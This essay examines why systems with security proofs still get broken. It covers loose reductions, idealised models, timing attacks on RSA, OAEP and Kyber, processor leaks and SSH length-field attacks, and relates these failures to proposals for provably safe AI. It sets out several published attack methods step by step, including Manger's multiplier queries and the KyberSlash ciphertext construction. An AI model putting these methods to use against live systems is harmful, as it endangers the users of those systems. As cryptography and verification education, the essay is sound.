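# Security proofs that met reality: what broken cryptography, verified kernels and verified compilers imply for guaranteed AI safety

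## What a security proof establishes

A security proof is a mathematical argument that no attacker of a described kind can break a stated property of a system, such as the secrecy of an encrypted message. Cryptographers have published such proofs since around 1980. Software engineers use a related method, formal verification, to produce a machine-checked proof that a program or design meets a written specification. Attempts to prove programs correct go back at least to the 1960s, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by the developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel with such a proof.

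Some researchers now want to use proofs to make advanced AI safe. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that no machine, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible, and they propose hardware that runs only programs carrying a checkable proof of safety. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe a wider family of schemes in which the guarantee holds relative to a mathematical model of the world. Earlier systems also came with proofs, and there is a record of what happened once people used and attacked them.

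### A theorem with conditions

The theorems behind these systems share one form. Let M be the model, the mathematical description of the system and its attacker. Let A₁ to Aₙ be the assumptions, statements about the system or the world that the proof takes as given, and let P be the property that somebody wants. Then:

*If A₁, …, Aₙ hold and M describes the system, then P holds.*

A security proof applies only to the model M. Whether M accurately describes a real machine is an empirical question that no proof can settle. In *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, Murray and van Oorschot (2018) explain that a proof is deductive, while the claim that a real system is secure is inductive and rests on observation. They quote a 2017 workshop report's claim that formal methods can prove a computer secure against all possible attacks "up to modeling assumptions", which limits the claim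 to attacks that the model can express. Murray and van Oorschot suspect that most academics who call a system secure mean it in this narrower sense, but that most other people take it to mean secure against all attacks.

They also sort the assumptions by who can do something about them. An operator can enforce some of them, for example by switching off a feature that the proof does not cover. Others concern the attacker's abilities, which defenders cannot control. The two see a moral hazard here, because a researcher can always make a proof go through by assuming a weaker attacker. Still others concern the system's surroundings, for example that the hardware works as its manual describes.

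### Reductions and refinements

Most security proofs in cryptography are reductions. The prover shows how to turn any attacker who breaks the scheme into a solver of a mathematical problem that people believe to be hard. Damgård, in *A “proof-reading” of some issues in cryptography*, prefers the name "security reduction" to "security proof" because nobody knows how to prove that the underlying problem is hard, so the result shows only that the scheme is secure if the problem is hard.

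A standard example uses the RSA encryption function. The public key is a pair of numbers (n, e), and the encryption of a message x is c = xᵉ mod n, the remainder when xᵉ is divided by n. The assumption is that no efficient method recovers x from c, n and e for a randomly chosen x. Suppose somebody has an efficient program that decrypts only one ciphertext in a hundred. To decrypt any c, they can pick a random number r and run the program on c·rᵉ mod n, which is the encryption of x·r. Because r is random, this is equally likely to be any ciphertext, so the program succeeds about one time in a hundred. They can check the answer by encrypting it, and pick a new r if it is wrong. After about a hundred tries they have x·r, and dividing by r (modulo n) gives x. An efficient program that decrypts one ciphertext in a hundred can therefore be used to decrypt all of them efficiently, so if the assumption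 is true, no such program exists.

The hundredfold slowdown matters. In Damgård's general form, an attack that takes time T gives a solver that takes time f(T), so if the problem needs at least time B, f(T) must be at least B. If the problem takes 2⁸⁰ steps and f(T) is close to T, the attacker also needs about 2⁸⁰ steps. If f(T) is T² instead, the theorem guarantees only 2⁴⁰ steps, which an ordinary computer can finish in minutes. The scheme may be much stronger, but the proof gives no reason to think so.

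The same arithmetic also shows how much the proof's guarantee depends on the attacker it assumes. Someone who holds c and can get the key's owner to decrypt other messages can submit c·rᵉ, receive x·r and divide by r to recover x. This breaks the encryption completely, but the reduction is still correct because it assumes an attacker who cannot request decryptions.

Formal verification of programs commonly relies on refinement. A specification states precisely what a system must do, and a refinement proof shows that the code behaves only in ways the specification allows. The seL4 developers call their kernel functionally correct in this sense.

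Suppose a routine allocates blocks of memory. Its specification requires it to return any free block on request and mark that block as taken. The code keeps a table and returns the free block with the lowest number. To prove that the code refines the specification, one defines a relation between the code's table and the specification's set of free blocks, and shows that the relation holds at the start. One then shows that whenever the code takes a step from a state where the relation holds, the specification permits a matching step, after which the relation holds again. By induction, the code matches the specification through any sequence of requests, which testing could never establish. But the specification does not restrict what the blocks contain, so a version of the code that returns a block still full of the previous user's passwords also satisfies it.

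### What remains to be trusted

The trusted computing base is all the hardware, software and tools that must work correctly for the proved property to hold in practice. The verification boundary separates software covered by machine-checked proofs from software that people trust without them. Both vary between projects. *ZKP Security Tools and Verification* (2026), a survey of tools for a branch of cryptography, points out that the trusted computing base depends on the verification method as well as the system, so two results called "verified" can rest on very different assumptions.

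*Granite* (2026), which presents a method for verifying processor designs, gives an unusually exact inventory of its trusted computing base. The processor design and all its submodules are outside the base because the proof covers them. The base consists of a contract of about 700 lines that states what the processor must do and what it may leak, models of the memory and of the outside world, the tool that prints the finished circuit in a hardware language, and the proof checker. A proof checker is the program that decides whether a formal proof is valid, and its small trusted core is called the kernel of the proof assistant (unrelated to an operating-system kernel such as seL4). This is a good trade because a reviewer can concentrate on a much shorter description of the processor instead of having to understand the entire design.

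### Six places where a proved system can fail

The attacker model may omit something that real attackers can do. Koblitz and Menezes (2019) give the example of smart cards in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*. Standard definitions of secure encryption let the attacker submit a whole message and receive the whole ciphertext. A smart card may instead return each block as soon as it has encrypted it, so the attacker can choose the next block after seeing the previous block's ciphertext. Joux, Martinet and Valette showed that a widely used mode of encryption is insecure under those conditions.

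A side channel is a physical or timing effect of a computation that reveals information but is absent from the model, such as the time a device takes to reject a malformed message. Koblitz and Menezes think it hopeless to look for one formal model of all such leaks, because they depend on how the device is built and how close the attacker can get to it. *Granite* shows that a proof can cover leaks that someone has anticipated and written into the contract. This is useful, but Koblitz and Menezes's objection still applies to all other leaks.

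A security proof may replace a real component with an idealised one. The best-known example is the random oracle, an idealised hash function that returns truly random answers. A real hash function condenses data into a short string by a fixed public procedure, so its input fully determines its output. Damgård notes that researchers have built schemes that are secure with a random oracle and insecure with every real hash function, but that they designed those schemes to fail. The blog post *how to prove false statements part 2* (2025) introduces a newer, less artificial result by Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov on the Fiat–Shamir method, which uses a hash function to replace the questions a verifier would otherwise ask a prover. They showed that a proving scheme that appears secure in one setting may not be. According to *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, a post on the cryptographer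 Bruce Schneier's site, the situations involved are still highly contrived and practical breaks are unlikely to follow.

Koblitz and Menezes consider random oracles fairly harmless. They worry more about proofs that idealise the algebra, and an attack on Bluetooth supports their concern. When two Bluetooth devices pair, they exchange points (x, y) on an elliptic curve, then each displays a six-digit number for the owner to compare. In 2009 Lindell published a security proof for this protocol. He treated the points as elements of an abstract group and assumed that the devices computed the six digits from the whole elements, but real devices used only the x-coordinates. Nine years later Biham and Neumann described an attack in which the attacker intercepts the exchange and sets both y-coordinates to zero. The six digits still match, and one time in four the two devices end up sharing the key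 zero, which the attacker knows.

A specification can be wrong or too narrow, as with the memory blocks above. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), on security software that AI coding agents wrote and proved correct, lists "a correct proof of a wrong specification" among the remaining risks and offers only human review as a safeguard against it. *Pre-QED* (2026) discusses OSS-Verify, a system that derives its specification from a fuzz harness, the small program that testers use to feed random inputs to a software library. This saves the considerable labour of writing a specification, but the proof covers only the calls that the harness makes, and other programs may well call the library differently.

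Unverified code around the proved part is another weak point. If a verified encryption routine requires a 32-byte key and the calling program passes a 16-byte one, the theorem does not apply. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) therefore treats it as a trust assumption that the calling code meets such conditions.

The tools, including the proof checker, can also have bugs. In that same project, two programs translate the source code into a form that the proof assistant Lean can process, and a mistake in either could produce a proof about a slightly different program. Lean's kernel must also be sound, but nobody needs to read or trust the proofs themselves, because Lean checks every one. Compiler bugs are a similar problem, because the proofs in *The Prover Is the Judge* are about source code, while the computer runs machine code produced by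 an unverified compiler.

Finally, a proof about software depends on how it models the hardware. Formal models normally assume that a memory cell changes only when something writes to it. Murray and van Oorschot discuss Rowhammer, an attack that violates this assumption by accessing one row of memory so rapidly that bits flip in the neighbouring rows. Their other example is Spectre, which became public in January 2018. Suppose a line of code reads an array only if an index lies within its bounds. In a reasonable model, one could have proved that this line affects only the parts of the processor's cache that belong to its own variables. But many modern processors guess the outcome of the bounds check and read ahead, and a wrong guess leaves traces elsewhere in the cache. A better model can include this behaviour, but Murray and van Oorschot say nothing guarantees that next year's model will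 not need some further exotic feature.

### Why the theorem survives, and when it does not

None of these failures refutes a theorem. A statement of the form "if A, then P" is false only when A holds and P does not. Rowhammer makes A false, so the theorem no longer applies to that machine, and one product can accurately be called both "proved secure" and "broken". If a faulty proof checker has accepted an invalid argument, however, the theorem about the program may be false. The longer conditional that also assumes the checker is sound remains true.

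The proof still had value. Murray and van Oorschot cite the view that a formal guarantee concentrates the remaining doubt on the assumptions, which tells both defenders and attackers where to look. Damgård gives the example of Bleichenbacher, who broke an older standard for RSA encryption by exploiting a flaw in how it used RSA, without making any progress on the RSA problem. That standard had no security reduction. Even a very loose reduction to the RSA problem would have ruled out such shortcuts, and in Damgård's experience design errors usually take this form.

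A flawed proof is a separate case, because it never established a theorem. Koblitz and Menezes list ten notable security proofs that turned out to have flaws, seven of them from the proceedings of two leading conferences. The error in the proof for OAEP, a method of preparing messages for RSA encryption, went unnoticed for seven years. Sometimes researchers can repair the proof or settle for a weaker result, and the system itself is unharmed.

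OCB2, a method for encrypting and authenticating messages together, was published in 2004 with a security proof and became an international standard in 2009. *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue, Iwata and colleagues, 2019) presents practical attacks on both its secrecy and its authenticity. The proof relied on a theorem that one of OCB2's building blocks is secure if the surrounding scheme observes certain restrictions, but OCB2 does not always observe them. A human reader can easily miss such an error, though a sound proof checker would reject the step if someone had written the restrictions down.

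## Timing attacks on encryption schemes with security proofs

OCB2 was broken because its proof contained a mistake. Timing attacks can break even schemes whose proofs are correct, because the attacks use the time a computer takes to decrypt a message, which the proofs leave out.

### What chosen-ciphertext security promises

Cryptographers generally expect public-key encryption to be secure against adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack. In *OAEP Reconsidered* (2001), Shoup defines this as a game. The attacker receives the public key and may send any ciphertexts to a decryption service, which returns the messages inside them. The attacker then writes two messages of equal length. The service picks one by coin toss, encrypts it and returns the target ciphertext. The attacker may keep submitting any ciphertext except the target, and then guesses which message the target contains. Random guessing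 succeeds half the time, so the attacker's advantage is |Pr[correct guess] − ½|. The scheme is secure if every efficient attacker has a negligible advantage.

Plain RSA fails this test, since the c·rᵉ trick works on the target. The definition is not cautious enough about timing, though it may otherwise seem overcautious, because few real servers decrypt whatever a stranger sends and return the result. For each ciphertext, the attacker in the game gets either a message or a refusal and learns nothing else about the computation, but a real attacker can also measure how long it takes.

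### Reading a key from a clock

Kocher, in *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (1996), showed that measuring how long private-key operations take can help an attacker find the secret key. RSA decryption raises the ciphertext y to a secret power x, modulo n. The usual method, square-and-multiply, works through the binary digits of x from the left. It starts with y for the leading 1. For each further digit, it squares the running result, and if the digit is 1, it also multiplies by y.

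Take two four-digit exponents, 9 (binary 1001) and 15 (binary 1111):

- For x = 9 the computer calculates y², y⁴, y⁸ and y⁹, which makes three squarings and one multiplication.
- For x = 15 it calculates y², y³, y⁶, y⁷, y¹⁴ and y¹⁵, which makes three squarings and three multiplications.

If each operation takes a millisecond, the first decryption takes 4 ms and the second 6 ms. Somebody who measures 4 ms knows that x has exactly one 1 after the leading digit, so it must be 9, 10 or 12.

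Knowing only the number of 1s in a key hundreds of digits long leaves almost all of the key unknown. Kocher's attack also finds their positions, because the time for a multiplication depends slightly on the numbers involved. Suppose the attacker knows y and wants the second digit of x. After the first squaring, the running result is y². If the second digit is 1, the computer next calculates y²·y, and if it is 0, the computer skips this step. Kocher first imagines a multiplication routine that is normally fast but on rare inputs takes longer than a whole normal decryption. The attacker works out for which values of y calculating y²·y is slow and looks up how long those decryptions took. If any were fast, the digit is 0, and if all were slow, it is probably 1. The attacker can then use the same measurements to find the remaining digits in order.

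Real routines vary much less. On a 120 MHz Pentium, Kocher measured an average of 1,167.8 microseconds per multiplication, with a standard deviation of 12. The attacker therefore needs statistics to test each guess at a digit. They predict how long that step would take for every message, subtract the predictions from the measured totals, and compute the variance of what remains. The variance falls if the guess is correct, because the subtraction removes a real source of variation, and rises if it is wrong, because the numbers subtracted are unrelated to the measurements. Kocher tested this on a Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which uses the same kind of exponentiation. With 250 timings, the correct guess gave the smaller variance in 2,168 of 2,450 comparisons, or 88.5%. After a wrong guess, later predictions stop matching the measurements, so the attacker can go back and correct it.

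The attacker learns the key from the machine that uses it, without solving the RSA problem, so a reduction to that problem does not rule out the attack.

Random delays, one defence Kocher considered, work badly because an attacker can average them out. In his example, delays with a standard deviation of one second raise the number of measurements needed from a thousand to ten million, which he did not consider an adequate margin. He warned that making every operation take the same time is hard because of compiler optimisations, memory caches and instructions whose speed depends on their inputs, all of which later attacks exploited.

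Kocher himself recommended blinding, which uses the algebra of the c·rᵉ attack as a defense. The computer picks a random r, decrypts c·rᵉ instead of c, and divides the result by r. The attacker no longer knows which number the computer is exponentiating, so they cannot predict how long any step will take. Blinding slows decryption only slightly, but Kocher conceded that it does not provably prevent timing attacks.

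### How OAEP got a correct proof

In 1998 Bleichenbacher broke the older standard for RSA encryption with roughly a million chosen ciphertexts. According to *How to Encrypt Properly with RSA* (Pointcheval, 2002), RSA-OAEP then became the natural successor. It was attractive partly because Bellare and Rogaway were thought to have proved it secure against chosen-ciphertext attacks in 1994.

OAEP scrambles a message before RSA encrypts it. Let G and H be hash functions, let ‖ join two strings, and let ⊕ be the bitwise "exclusive or", which cancels itself if one applies it twice. To encrypt m, the sender appends a row of zeros, picks a random string u and computes

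s = (m ‖ 00…0) ⊕ G(u)

t = u ⊕ H(s)

c = RSA(s ‖ t).

The owner of the private key recovers s and t, computes u = t ⊕ H(s) and then s ⊕ G(u), and accepts the message only if the k₁ zeros are in place. Tampering with c almost always produces garbage, and a random string passes the check with probability 2^(−k₁).

Bellare and Rogaway treated G and H as random oracles. They reasoned that anyone who makes a valid ciphertext must have computed G(u) and H(s). An observer who sees those hash computations can recover the message without the private key, so the attacker learns nothing new from the decryption service.

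Shoup noticed that this overlooks the target, which the attacker did not make. Call its values u*, s* and t*. Shoup describes an attacker who can invert the RSA step and so knows s* and t*. This attacker picks a change Δ to the message and submits the encryption of

s = s* ⊕ (Δ ‖ 00…0)

t = t* ⊕ H(s*) ⊕ H(s).

The decryption service computes t ⊕ H(s) = t* ⊕ H(s*), which is u*, the target's random string. The mask G(u*) cancels, the zeros are correct, and the service returns m ⊕ Δ, from which the attacker recovers m. But the attacker never computed G(u*), so an observer of their hash computations could not have answered the query. The procedure assumes the ability to invert RSA, so it is not an attack on OAEP, but the reduction fails because it cannot turn this attacker into a solver of the RSA problem.

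Shoup then proved that no standard reduction treating the encryption function as a black box could close the gap. The 1994 argument covers only attackers who lose access to the decryption service once they receive the target, which is a much less useful guarantee. Shoup stressed that RSA-OAEP might still be secure, and sketched a proof for the public exponent e = 3 that uses algebraic properties of RSA.

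*RSA–OAEP is Secure under the RSA Assumption* (Fujisaki, Okamoto and colleagues, 2001) extended the result to every exponent. The proof assumes that it is hard to recover even the part s from RSA(s ‖ t), and the paper shows that for RSA this is equivalent to the ordinary assumption. The proof still uses random oracles, and the reduction is loose. The solver has to try every pair of hash computations, so if an attacker computes each hash 2⁴⁰ times, the solver evaluates RSA about 2⁸⁰ times. Shoup had a more efficient general reduction for a variant called OAEP+, but he thought even that one was too inefficient to mean much for 1024-bit RSA.

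*Beyond Provable Security Verifiable IND-CCA Security of OAEP* (2011) presents a machine-checked proof of OAEP under the assumption about s, and a small proof checker can verify the proof independently. It also fixes minor glitches in the published proofs. A gap like the one Shoup found is therefore very unlikely to remain, but the next attack did not rely on a gap in the proof.

### Manger's attack

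The CRYPTO 2001 proceedings contain both Shoup's paper and the repair. They also contain Manger's *A Chosen Ciphertext Attack on RSA Optimal Asymmetric Encryption Padding (OAEP)*, which describes how to recover messages encrypted with RSA-OAEP as specified in PKCS #1 version 2.0, the industry standard at the time.

In the theorem, the encryption function permutes strings of a fixed number of bits. Real RSA works on numbers below n, which is not a power of two, so the standard makes the scrambled message one byte shorter than n. If n is k bytes long, every valid scrambled message is a number m below B = 2⁸⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾. Decryption therefore includes a step that is missing from the theorem. The computer first checks whether the decrypted number is below B and refuses if it is not. It then undoes the scrambling and checks the zeros, and refuses if they are wrong, so the implementation has two kinds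 of refusal where the game has one.

An attacker who can tell them apart and has captured a ciphertext c can choose a multiplier a and submit aᵉ·c mod n. The server decrypts this to a·m mod n, and its reaction reveals whether that number is below B.

A small example shows why this is enough. Let n = 1003, B = 100 and the secret m = 37. The attacker knows only that m is below 100.

| Multiplier a | a·m mod 1003 (hidden from the attacker) | Below 100? | Values of m still possible |
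|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74 | yes | 0–49 |
| 4 | 148 | no | 25–49 |
| 22 | 814 | no | 25–45 |
| 24 | 888 | no | 25–41 |
| 26 | 962 | no | 25–38 |
| 28 | 33 | yes | 36–38 |
| 56 | 66 | yes | 36–37 |
| 196 | 231 | no | 37 |

The attacker first doubles the multiplier until a·m passes B. They then raise it in small steps until a·m passes n and starts again from zero. After that, they choose each multiplier so that the possible values of a·m lie on both sides of a boundary, and each reply rules out about half of them. Once the attacker has found the scrambled message, they can unscramble it because G and H are public.

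The attack takes about 1,100 queries for a 1024-bit key and about 2,200 for a 2048-bit key. It recovers one message, not the private key, but it needs roughly a thousandth of the queries that Bleichenbacher needed against the standard without a security proof.

PKCS #1 version 2.0 warned that the two error messages must be the same. Manger considered this far too fragile. An extra full stop in one message, or a more detailed entry in a log file that many employees can read, is enough to distinguish them. Even identical messages may arrive at different times, because the second error is sent only after several hash computations. One of these hashes a parameter string that the attacker supplies and can make any length. If the software computes this hash after the size check, the attacker can send ten megabytes of parameters and, as Manger puts it, "do the attack with a wristwatch". That hash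 involves neither the private key nor the message, so even a careful programmer would have little reason to worry about when it runs.

Manger argued that many implementations were likely to be susceptible, though he did not demonstrate the attack on a particular product. A programmer who knows about the problem can avoid it, but could not learn about it from the theorem, because the theorem does not describe the size check.

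### KyberSlash

Kyber is a newer scheme designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. The US standards institute NIST has standardised it as ML-KEM. Two parties use it to agree on a secret key. One encrypts a random message with the other's public key, and both derive the secret key from that message. Recovering the message from the ciphertext is called decapsulation.

Kyber gets its chosen-ciphertext security from a method by Fujisaki and Okamoto, two of the four people who repaired the OAEP proof. After decrypting, the receiver encrypts the message again and compares the result with the ciphertext it received. If they differ, the receiver derives a fake key that looks random to the sender instead of returning an error, so an attacker has no error messages to distinguish.

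The timing can still differ. *KyberSlash* (Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2025) reports two timing leaks in Kyber's official reference code and in several other libraries. The programmers had carefully avoided branches and memory accesses that depend on secrets, but the code divided secret numbers by 3329, a constant in Kyber, and division takes longer on some inputs than on others. Compilers usually avoid this problem by replacing division by a constant with a multiplication, so a programmer who checked the compiled program would probably have seen a multiplication. But the widely used compiler gcc generally keeps the division when set to produce smaller code, a very common setting for small devices.

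The first leak, KyberSlash1, occurs when the receiver turns numbers into message bits. For each number t between 0 and 3328, the program divides 2t + 1664 by 3329 and keeps the last bit of the quotient. On a Raspberry Pi 2, the division takes at least 20 processor cycles longer when 2t + 1664 is at least 3329, which means t is at least 833. The attacker builds a ciphertext that makes one of these numbers t = 208 − 72s mod 3329, where s is one of the 512 small integers in the secret key, each between −3 and 3. If s = 3, t is −8 mod 3329, or 3321, and the division is slow. For every other s, t is between 64 and 424 and the division is fast. The ciphertext keeps the other divisions slow whatever the secret is, so a slower decapsulation means that s = 3. The attacker uses other multipliers to test for the other values.

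Real measurements are noisy, so the attack repeats them, using up to about 1.8 million decapsulations in total. A program running on the same Raspberry Pi recovered the full key in all ten runs, which took between 2 and 3.5 hours each.

KyberSlash2 is faster, and it uses the re-encryption step that Kyber includes for chosen-ciphertext security. The attacker sends a ciphertext that decrypts to one of two messages, depending on one number in the key. The messages differ in a single bit, but their re-encryptions are completely different, and the divisions in them take different amounts of time. On an Arm Cortex-M4, a small processor for embedded devices, Bernstein and colleagues recovered the key in about four minutes, again in ten out of ten runs. The attack used 6,144 ciphertexts, and decapsulation took 33 seconds of the four minutes.

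In that test the target device counted its own cycles and reported them. The attack also worked when a separate device did the timing, so an attacker does not always need to run code on the target. Faster processors are harder to attack. The one reported attempt on a Cortex-A55 succeeded, but it took 36,864,000 decapsulations. Maintainers of the affected libraries quickly patched them.

### Constant-time programming

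The usual defense against timing attacks is constant-time programming. Despite the name, the running time may depend on public data, such as the length of a message, but not on secrets. In practice, programmers make sure that secrets don't affect which instruction runs next or which memory address the program accesses. KyberSlash shows why they also need to avoid using secrets as inputs to instructions whose speed depends on their inputs.

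Suppose a program should return p if a secret bit b is 1 and q if it is 0. An ordinary "if" breaks the first rule. A constant-time version computes both p and q and forms the mask M = −b, which in computer arithmetic is all ones if b is 1 and all zeros if b is 0. It then returns (p AND M) OR (q AND NOT M), which takes the same steps either way. Square-and-multiply can use this trick by always calculating the product and discarding it when the digit is 0. Kocher pointed out that this is not enough, because the time each squaring takes still depends on the number being squared. The multiplication routine must also be constant-time.

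An advantage of these rules is that they can be stated as a theorem. If all runs of a program with the same public inputs execute the same instructions in the same order and access the same addresses, whatever the secrets, then an attacker who sees only the instructions and addresses learns nothing about the secrets from them. Stating the rules this way includes the leak in the model, as *Granite* does for processors.

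Almeida, Barbosa and colleagues (2013), in *Certified computer-aided cryptography*, did this for RSA-OAEP. The attacker in their proof sees the answer to each query and the sequence of program points that the decryption passed through. Manger's two refusals would show up in that sequence, so a security proof has to rule out this kind of leak. Their tools generate machine code that keeps the proved property. However, the guarantee relies on trusted libraries for the complex arithmetic, and it doesn't cover caches or the speed of individual instructions, which a list of program points doesn't record. Many other verification projects, including most of the work on seL4, leave out timing altogether.

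Testing for timing leaks takes less work than proving their absence. Langley's tool ctgrind marks secret data as uninitialised memory and runs the program under Valgrind, a debugging tool that reports when a branch or an address depends on such memory. Bernstein and colleagues extended Valgrind to report variable-time instructions too, and it then detected the divisions in Kyber. They also ran it on more than 1,000 implementations of cryptographic algorithms and found various other potential leaks. Such a test covers only one compiled version of a program and the paths it takes during the run, so they propose formal verification as a stricter way to exclude variable-time instructions.

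### Compilers that put the branches back

Compilers may change a program in any way that preserves its results, even if the change alters its running time. A compiler that recognises the mask trick as an "if" can replace it with a branch, which is often faster.

Compilers often introduce such leaks. *Breaking Bad* (2024) examines cryptographic libraries whose developers follow constant-time rules, and finds compiler-introduced leaks on every processor architecture, compiler version and optimisation level in the study. Besides turning masks into branches, compilers split up complex conditions and made loops stop early. Some special compilers guarantee constant-time output, but the paper finds that they lag behind ordinary ones in speed, features and the range of processors they support.

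One solution is to verify the machine code itself, or the assembly language just above it, so that the proof doesn't depend on an ordinary compiler. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, writes that the tools Jasmin and Vale provide guarantees at this level against certain classes of side channels. However, assembly code is specific to one type of processor, so developers need separate code for each.

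Bhargavan, who helped discover KyberSlash, works on libcrux, a partly verified library that includes ML-KEM and has had bugs in its unverified parts. As of February 2026, libcrux has no formal guarantee that the compiled program resists side-channel attacks. Its developers rely on careful coding, as other libraries do, and plan to work with specialists to verify the compiled code. Bhargavan asks anyone for whom side channels are a crucial threat to talk to his company before using the library. Proofs of constant-time behaviour for machine code are available in 2026, but a library described as "verified" may well not have one.

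### Processors that break the rules

Two further attacks show that constant-time code can leak on real processors even when there is a correct proof about the machine code.

GoFetch, an attack that Boru Chen and colleagues published in 2024, exploits a feature of Apple's M-series chips. To save time, these chips search data from memory for values that resemble addresses and load the contents of those addresses into the cache in advance. The second rule of constant-time programming forbids a program to use a secret as an address, but here the processor does so even when the program doesn't. The attacker sends inputs that make an intermediate value look like an address only if a guess about the key is correct, then checks whether the cache has changed. The researchers used this method to extract keys from constant-time implementations of RSA, Diffie–Hellman and Kyber. Their program had to run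 on the same machine as the victim's. On the M3, software can switch the feature off by setting a processor bit meant for constant-time code, but the M1 and M2 lack this option.

Hertzbleed, published in 2022 by Yingchen Wang and colleagues, needs no such access. As Bernstein and colleagues note, many processors vary their clock speed according to how much power they use, so differences in power become differences in time. Power use depends slightly on the data, so a program can execute the same instructions in the same number of cycles and still take longer on some secrets than on others. Wang and colleagues attacked constant-time implementations of SIKE, another scheme meant to resist quantum computers. They sent inputs that filled a long stretch of the calculation with zeros if a guess about a key bit was right. Calculating with zeros takes less power, so the processor ran faster, and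 the researchers could measure the difference over a network. Mathematicians broke SIKE itself a few weeks later, but processors still vary their clock speed with power use.

Constant-time code is still worth using. It stops Kocher's and Manger's attacks. GoFetch and Hertzbleed can still work against it, but they require a suitable processor and usually a way for the attacker to control the calculation's intermediate values. Blinding can prevent that control, at least for RSA.

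A proof can also cover more of the processor. A leakage contract like the one in *Granite* could require that the processor treat a value as an address only if the program does, and a chip with the prefetcher that GoFetch exploits would violate it. Hertzbleed is harder to exclude. A model that counts clock cycles cannot express the attack, because the number of cycles stays the same and only their length changes.

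## SSH and Wi-Fi: protocol proofs that left out part of the protocol

GoFetch and Hertzbleed rely on processor behaviour that encryption standards do not describe. The best-known attacks on SSH and on Wi-Fi encryption instead use steps described in the protocols' public documents. Researchers had proved theorems about both protocols, but their models left those steps out.

### How SSH builds a packet

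Administrators use SSH (Secure Shell) to log in to a remote computer and run commands there over an encrypted connection. In *Terrapin Attack*, Bäumer, Brinkmann and Schwenk (2023) put the number of SSH servers on the open internet at over 15 million.

In the original format, the sender's software turns a message into a packet as follows:

1. It puts a four-byte length field and a one-byte padding length in front of the message, and adds at least four bytes of random padding so that the packet fills whole blocks. With the AES cipher, a block is 16 bytes.
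2. It computes an authentication tag, a short code that only someone with the secret key can produce, from the packet and a sequence number. Both ends count packets for themselves, so the number never travels over the network. If somebody deletes or reorders packets, the two counts disagree and the tag is wrong.
3. It encrypts the packet, including the length field, and appends the tag.

Encrypting the length makes it harder for an eavesdropper to see where packets begin and end. The usual method of encryption was CBC mode, which chains the blocks together. If F is the block cipher with the secret key, the sender encrypts the message blocks p₁, p₂, … as

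cᵢ = F(cᵢ₋₁ ⊕ pᵢ),

and the receiver recovers them as pᵢ = cᵢ₋₁ ⊕ F⁻¹(cᵢ). For the first block of a packet, SSH uses the last ciphertext block of the previous packet as c₀.

### The proof of 2002

This chaining lets an attacker who knows c₀ in advance and can choose messages tell which of two messages the sender encrypted. Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre (2002), in *Breaking and Provably Repairing the SSH Authenticated Encryption Scheme*, therefore proposed several small changes to SSH and proved that the modified versions protect both secrecy and integrity against chosen-ciphertext attacks. One version keeps CBC but uses a random c₀ for each packet. Another uses counter mode, in which the sender encrypts successive values of a counter and combines the results with the message by ⊕. The IETF's *The Secure Shell (SSH) Transport Layer Encryption Modes* (2006), an official internet standard, cites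 these proofs as showing how to modify SSH so that it provably resists such attacks.

In the model behind these proofs, decryption is a single step. The receiver takes a complete packet and returns either the message or an error, which is the same for every failure. A real server receives a stream of bytes. It has to decrypt the length field to find out where the packet ends, but it cannot check the tag until the whole packet has arrived, so it must act on the length field before it can know whether somebody has tampered with that field.

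### Reading 32 bits from a length field

In 2009 Albrecht, Paterson and Watson, in *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH*, turned this into an attack on OpenSSH, by far the most common SSH software. It works like this:

1. The attacker records a ciphertext block c whose contents p they want, and the block b before it. By the CBC formula, p = b ⊕ F⁻¹(c).
2. They wait until the connection is quiet and send c again as the first block of a new packet. If d was the last ciphertext block before it, the server computes q = d ⊕ F⁻¹(c). It follows that p = q ⊕ b ⊕ d. The attacker has seen b and d, so every bit of q they learn gives them a bit of p.
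3. The server reads the first 32 bits of q as a length. If the length is below 5 or above 2¹⁸, OpenSSH sends an error message and disconnects. Because q is effectively random, it passes this check about once in 2¹⁴ tries, and then its first 14 bits are zero.
4. OpenSSH next checks that a packet of this length would fill whole blocks. If it would not, the server disconnects without an error message, so the attacker can tell that the length passed the previous check. Otherwise the server waits for the rest of the packet.
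5. The attacker now sends random blocks one at a time. Once the server has enough bytes, it checks the tag, finds it wrong and disconnects. The number of bytes it accepted reveals the length, and with it 32 bits of q and of p.

Suppose the server disconnects after receiving the first block, 1,008 more bytes and the tag. The length field counts the bytes between itself and the tag, so its value was 12 + 1,008 = 1,020, which is 22 zeros followed by 1111111100 in 32-bit binary. Combining these 32 bits with the first 32 bits of b and d by ⊕ gives the first 32 bits of the secret block.

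The attack recovers 14 bits with probability 2⁻¹⁴ and 32 bits with probability 2⁻¹⁸, or about one in 262,000. A random guess at 14 bits would be right just as often, but an attacker using the attack knows when it has succeeded. Each attempt usually ends the connection, so the attack is most useful against a secret, such as a password, that a client sends at the same position every time it reconnects. By carefully choosing when to inject the block, an attacker can recover 32 bits of such a secret in at most 2¹⁴ + 2⁴, or 16,400, connections.

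Albrecht and colleagues recovered 32 bits reliably after altering the server so that about one length in four passed the first check. Against the unaltered server, they recovered 14 bits several times but never 32 in the time they had. The attack was therefore slow and easy to notice, but it revealed message contents, which nobody had expected of SSH. Removing the length checks would have made things worse because the attack would then always succeed, though it would need about 2²⁷ blocks on average.

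The proof also failed to protect at least one of the repaired versions. Albrecht and colleagues considered adding the version with a random c₀ to OpenSSH in the obvious way. An attacker could then choose c₀ and tell with certainty which of two chosen messages the sender had encrypted. The theorem rules this out, but only for attackers who submit whole packets and see one kind of error.

Counter mode resists the attack because the server decrypts a replayed block with a new counter value, so the length it reads reveals nothing about the block's original contents. *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption* (Paterson and Watson, 2010) proved that SSH in counter mode is secure in a larger model. In this model, the attacker can deliver a ciphertext in fragments, and the receiver, like OpenSSH, buffers incomplete packets and uses the decrypted length to decide how long to wait. Paterson and Watson wrote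 that the 2009 attacks "partially invalidate" the earlier analysis.

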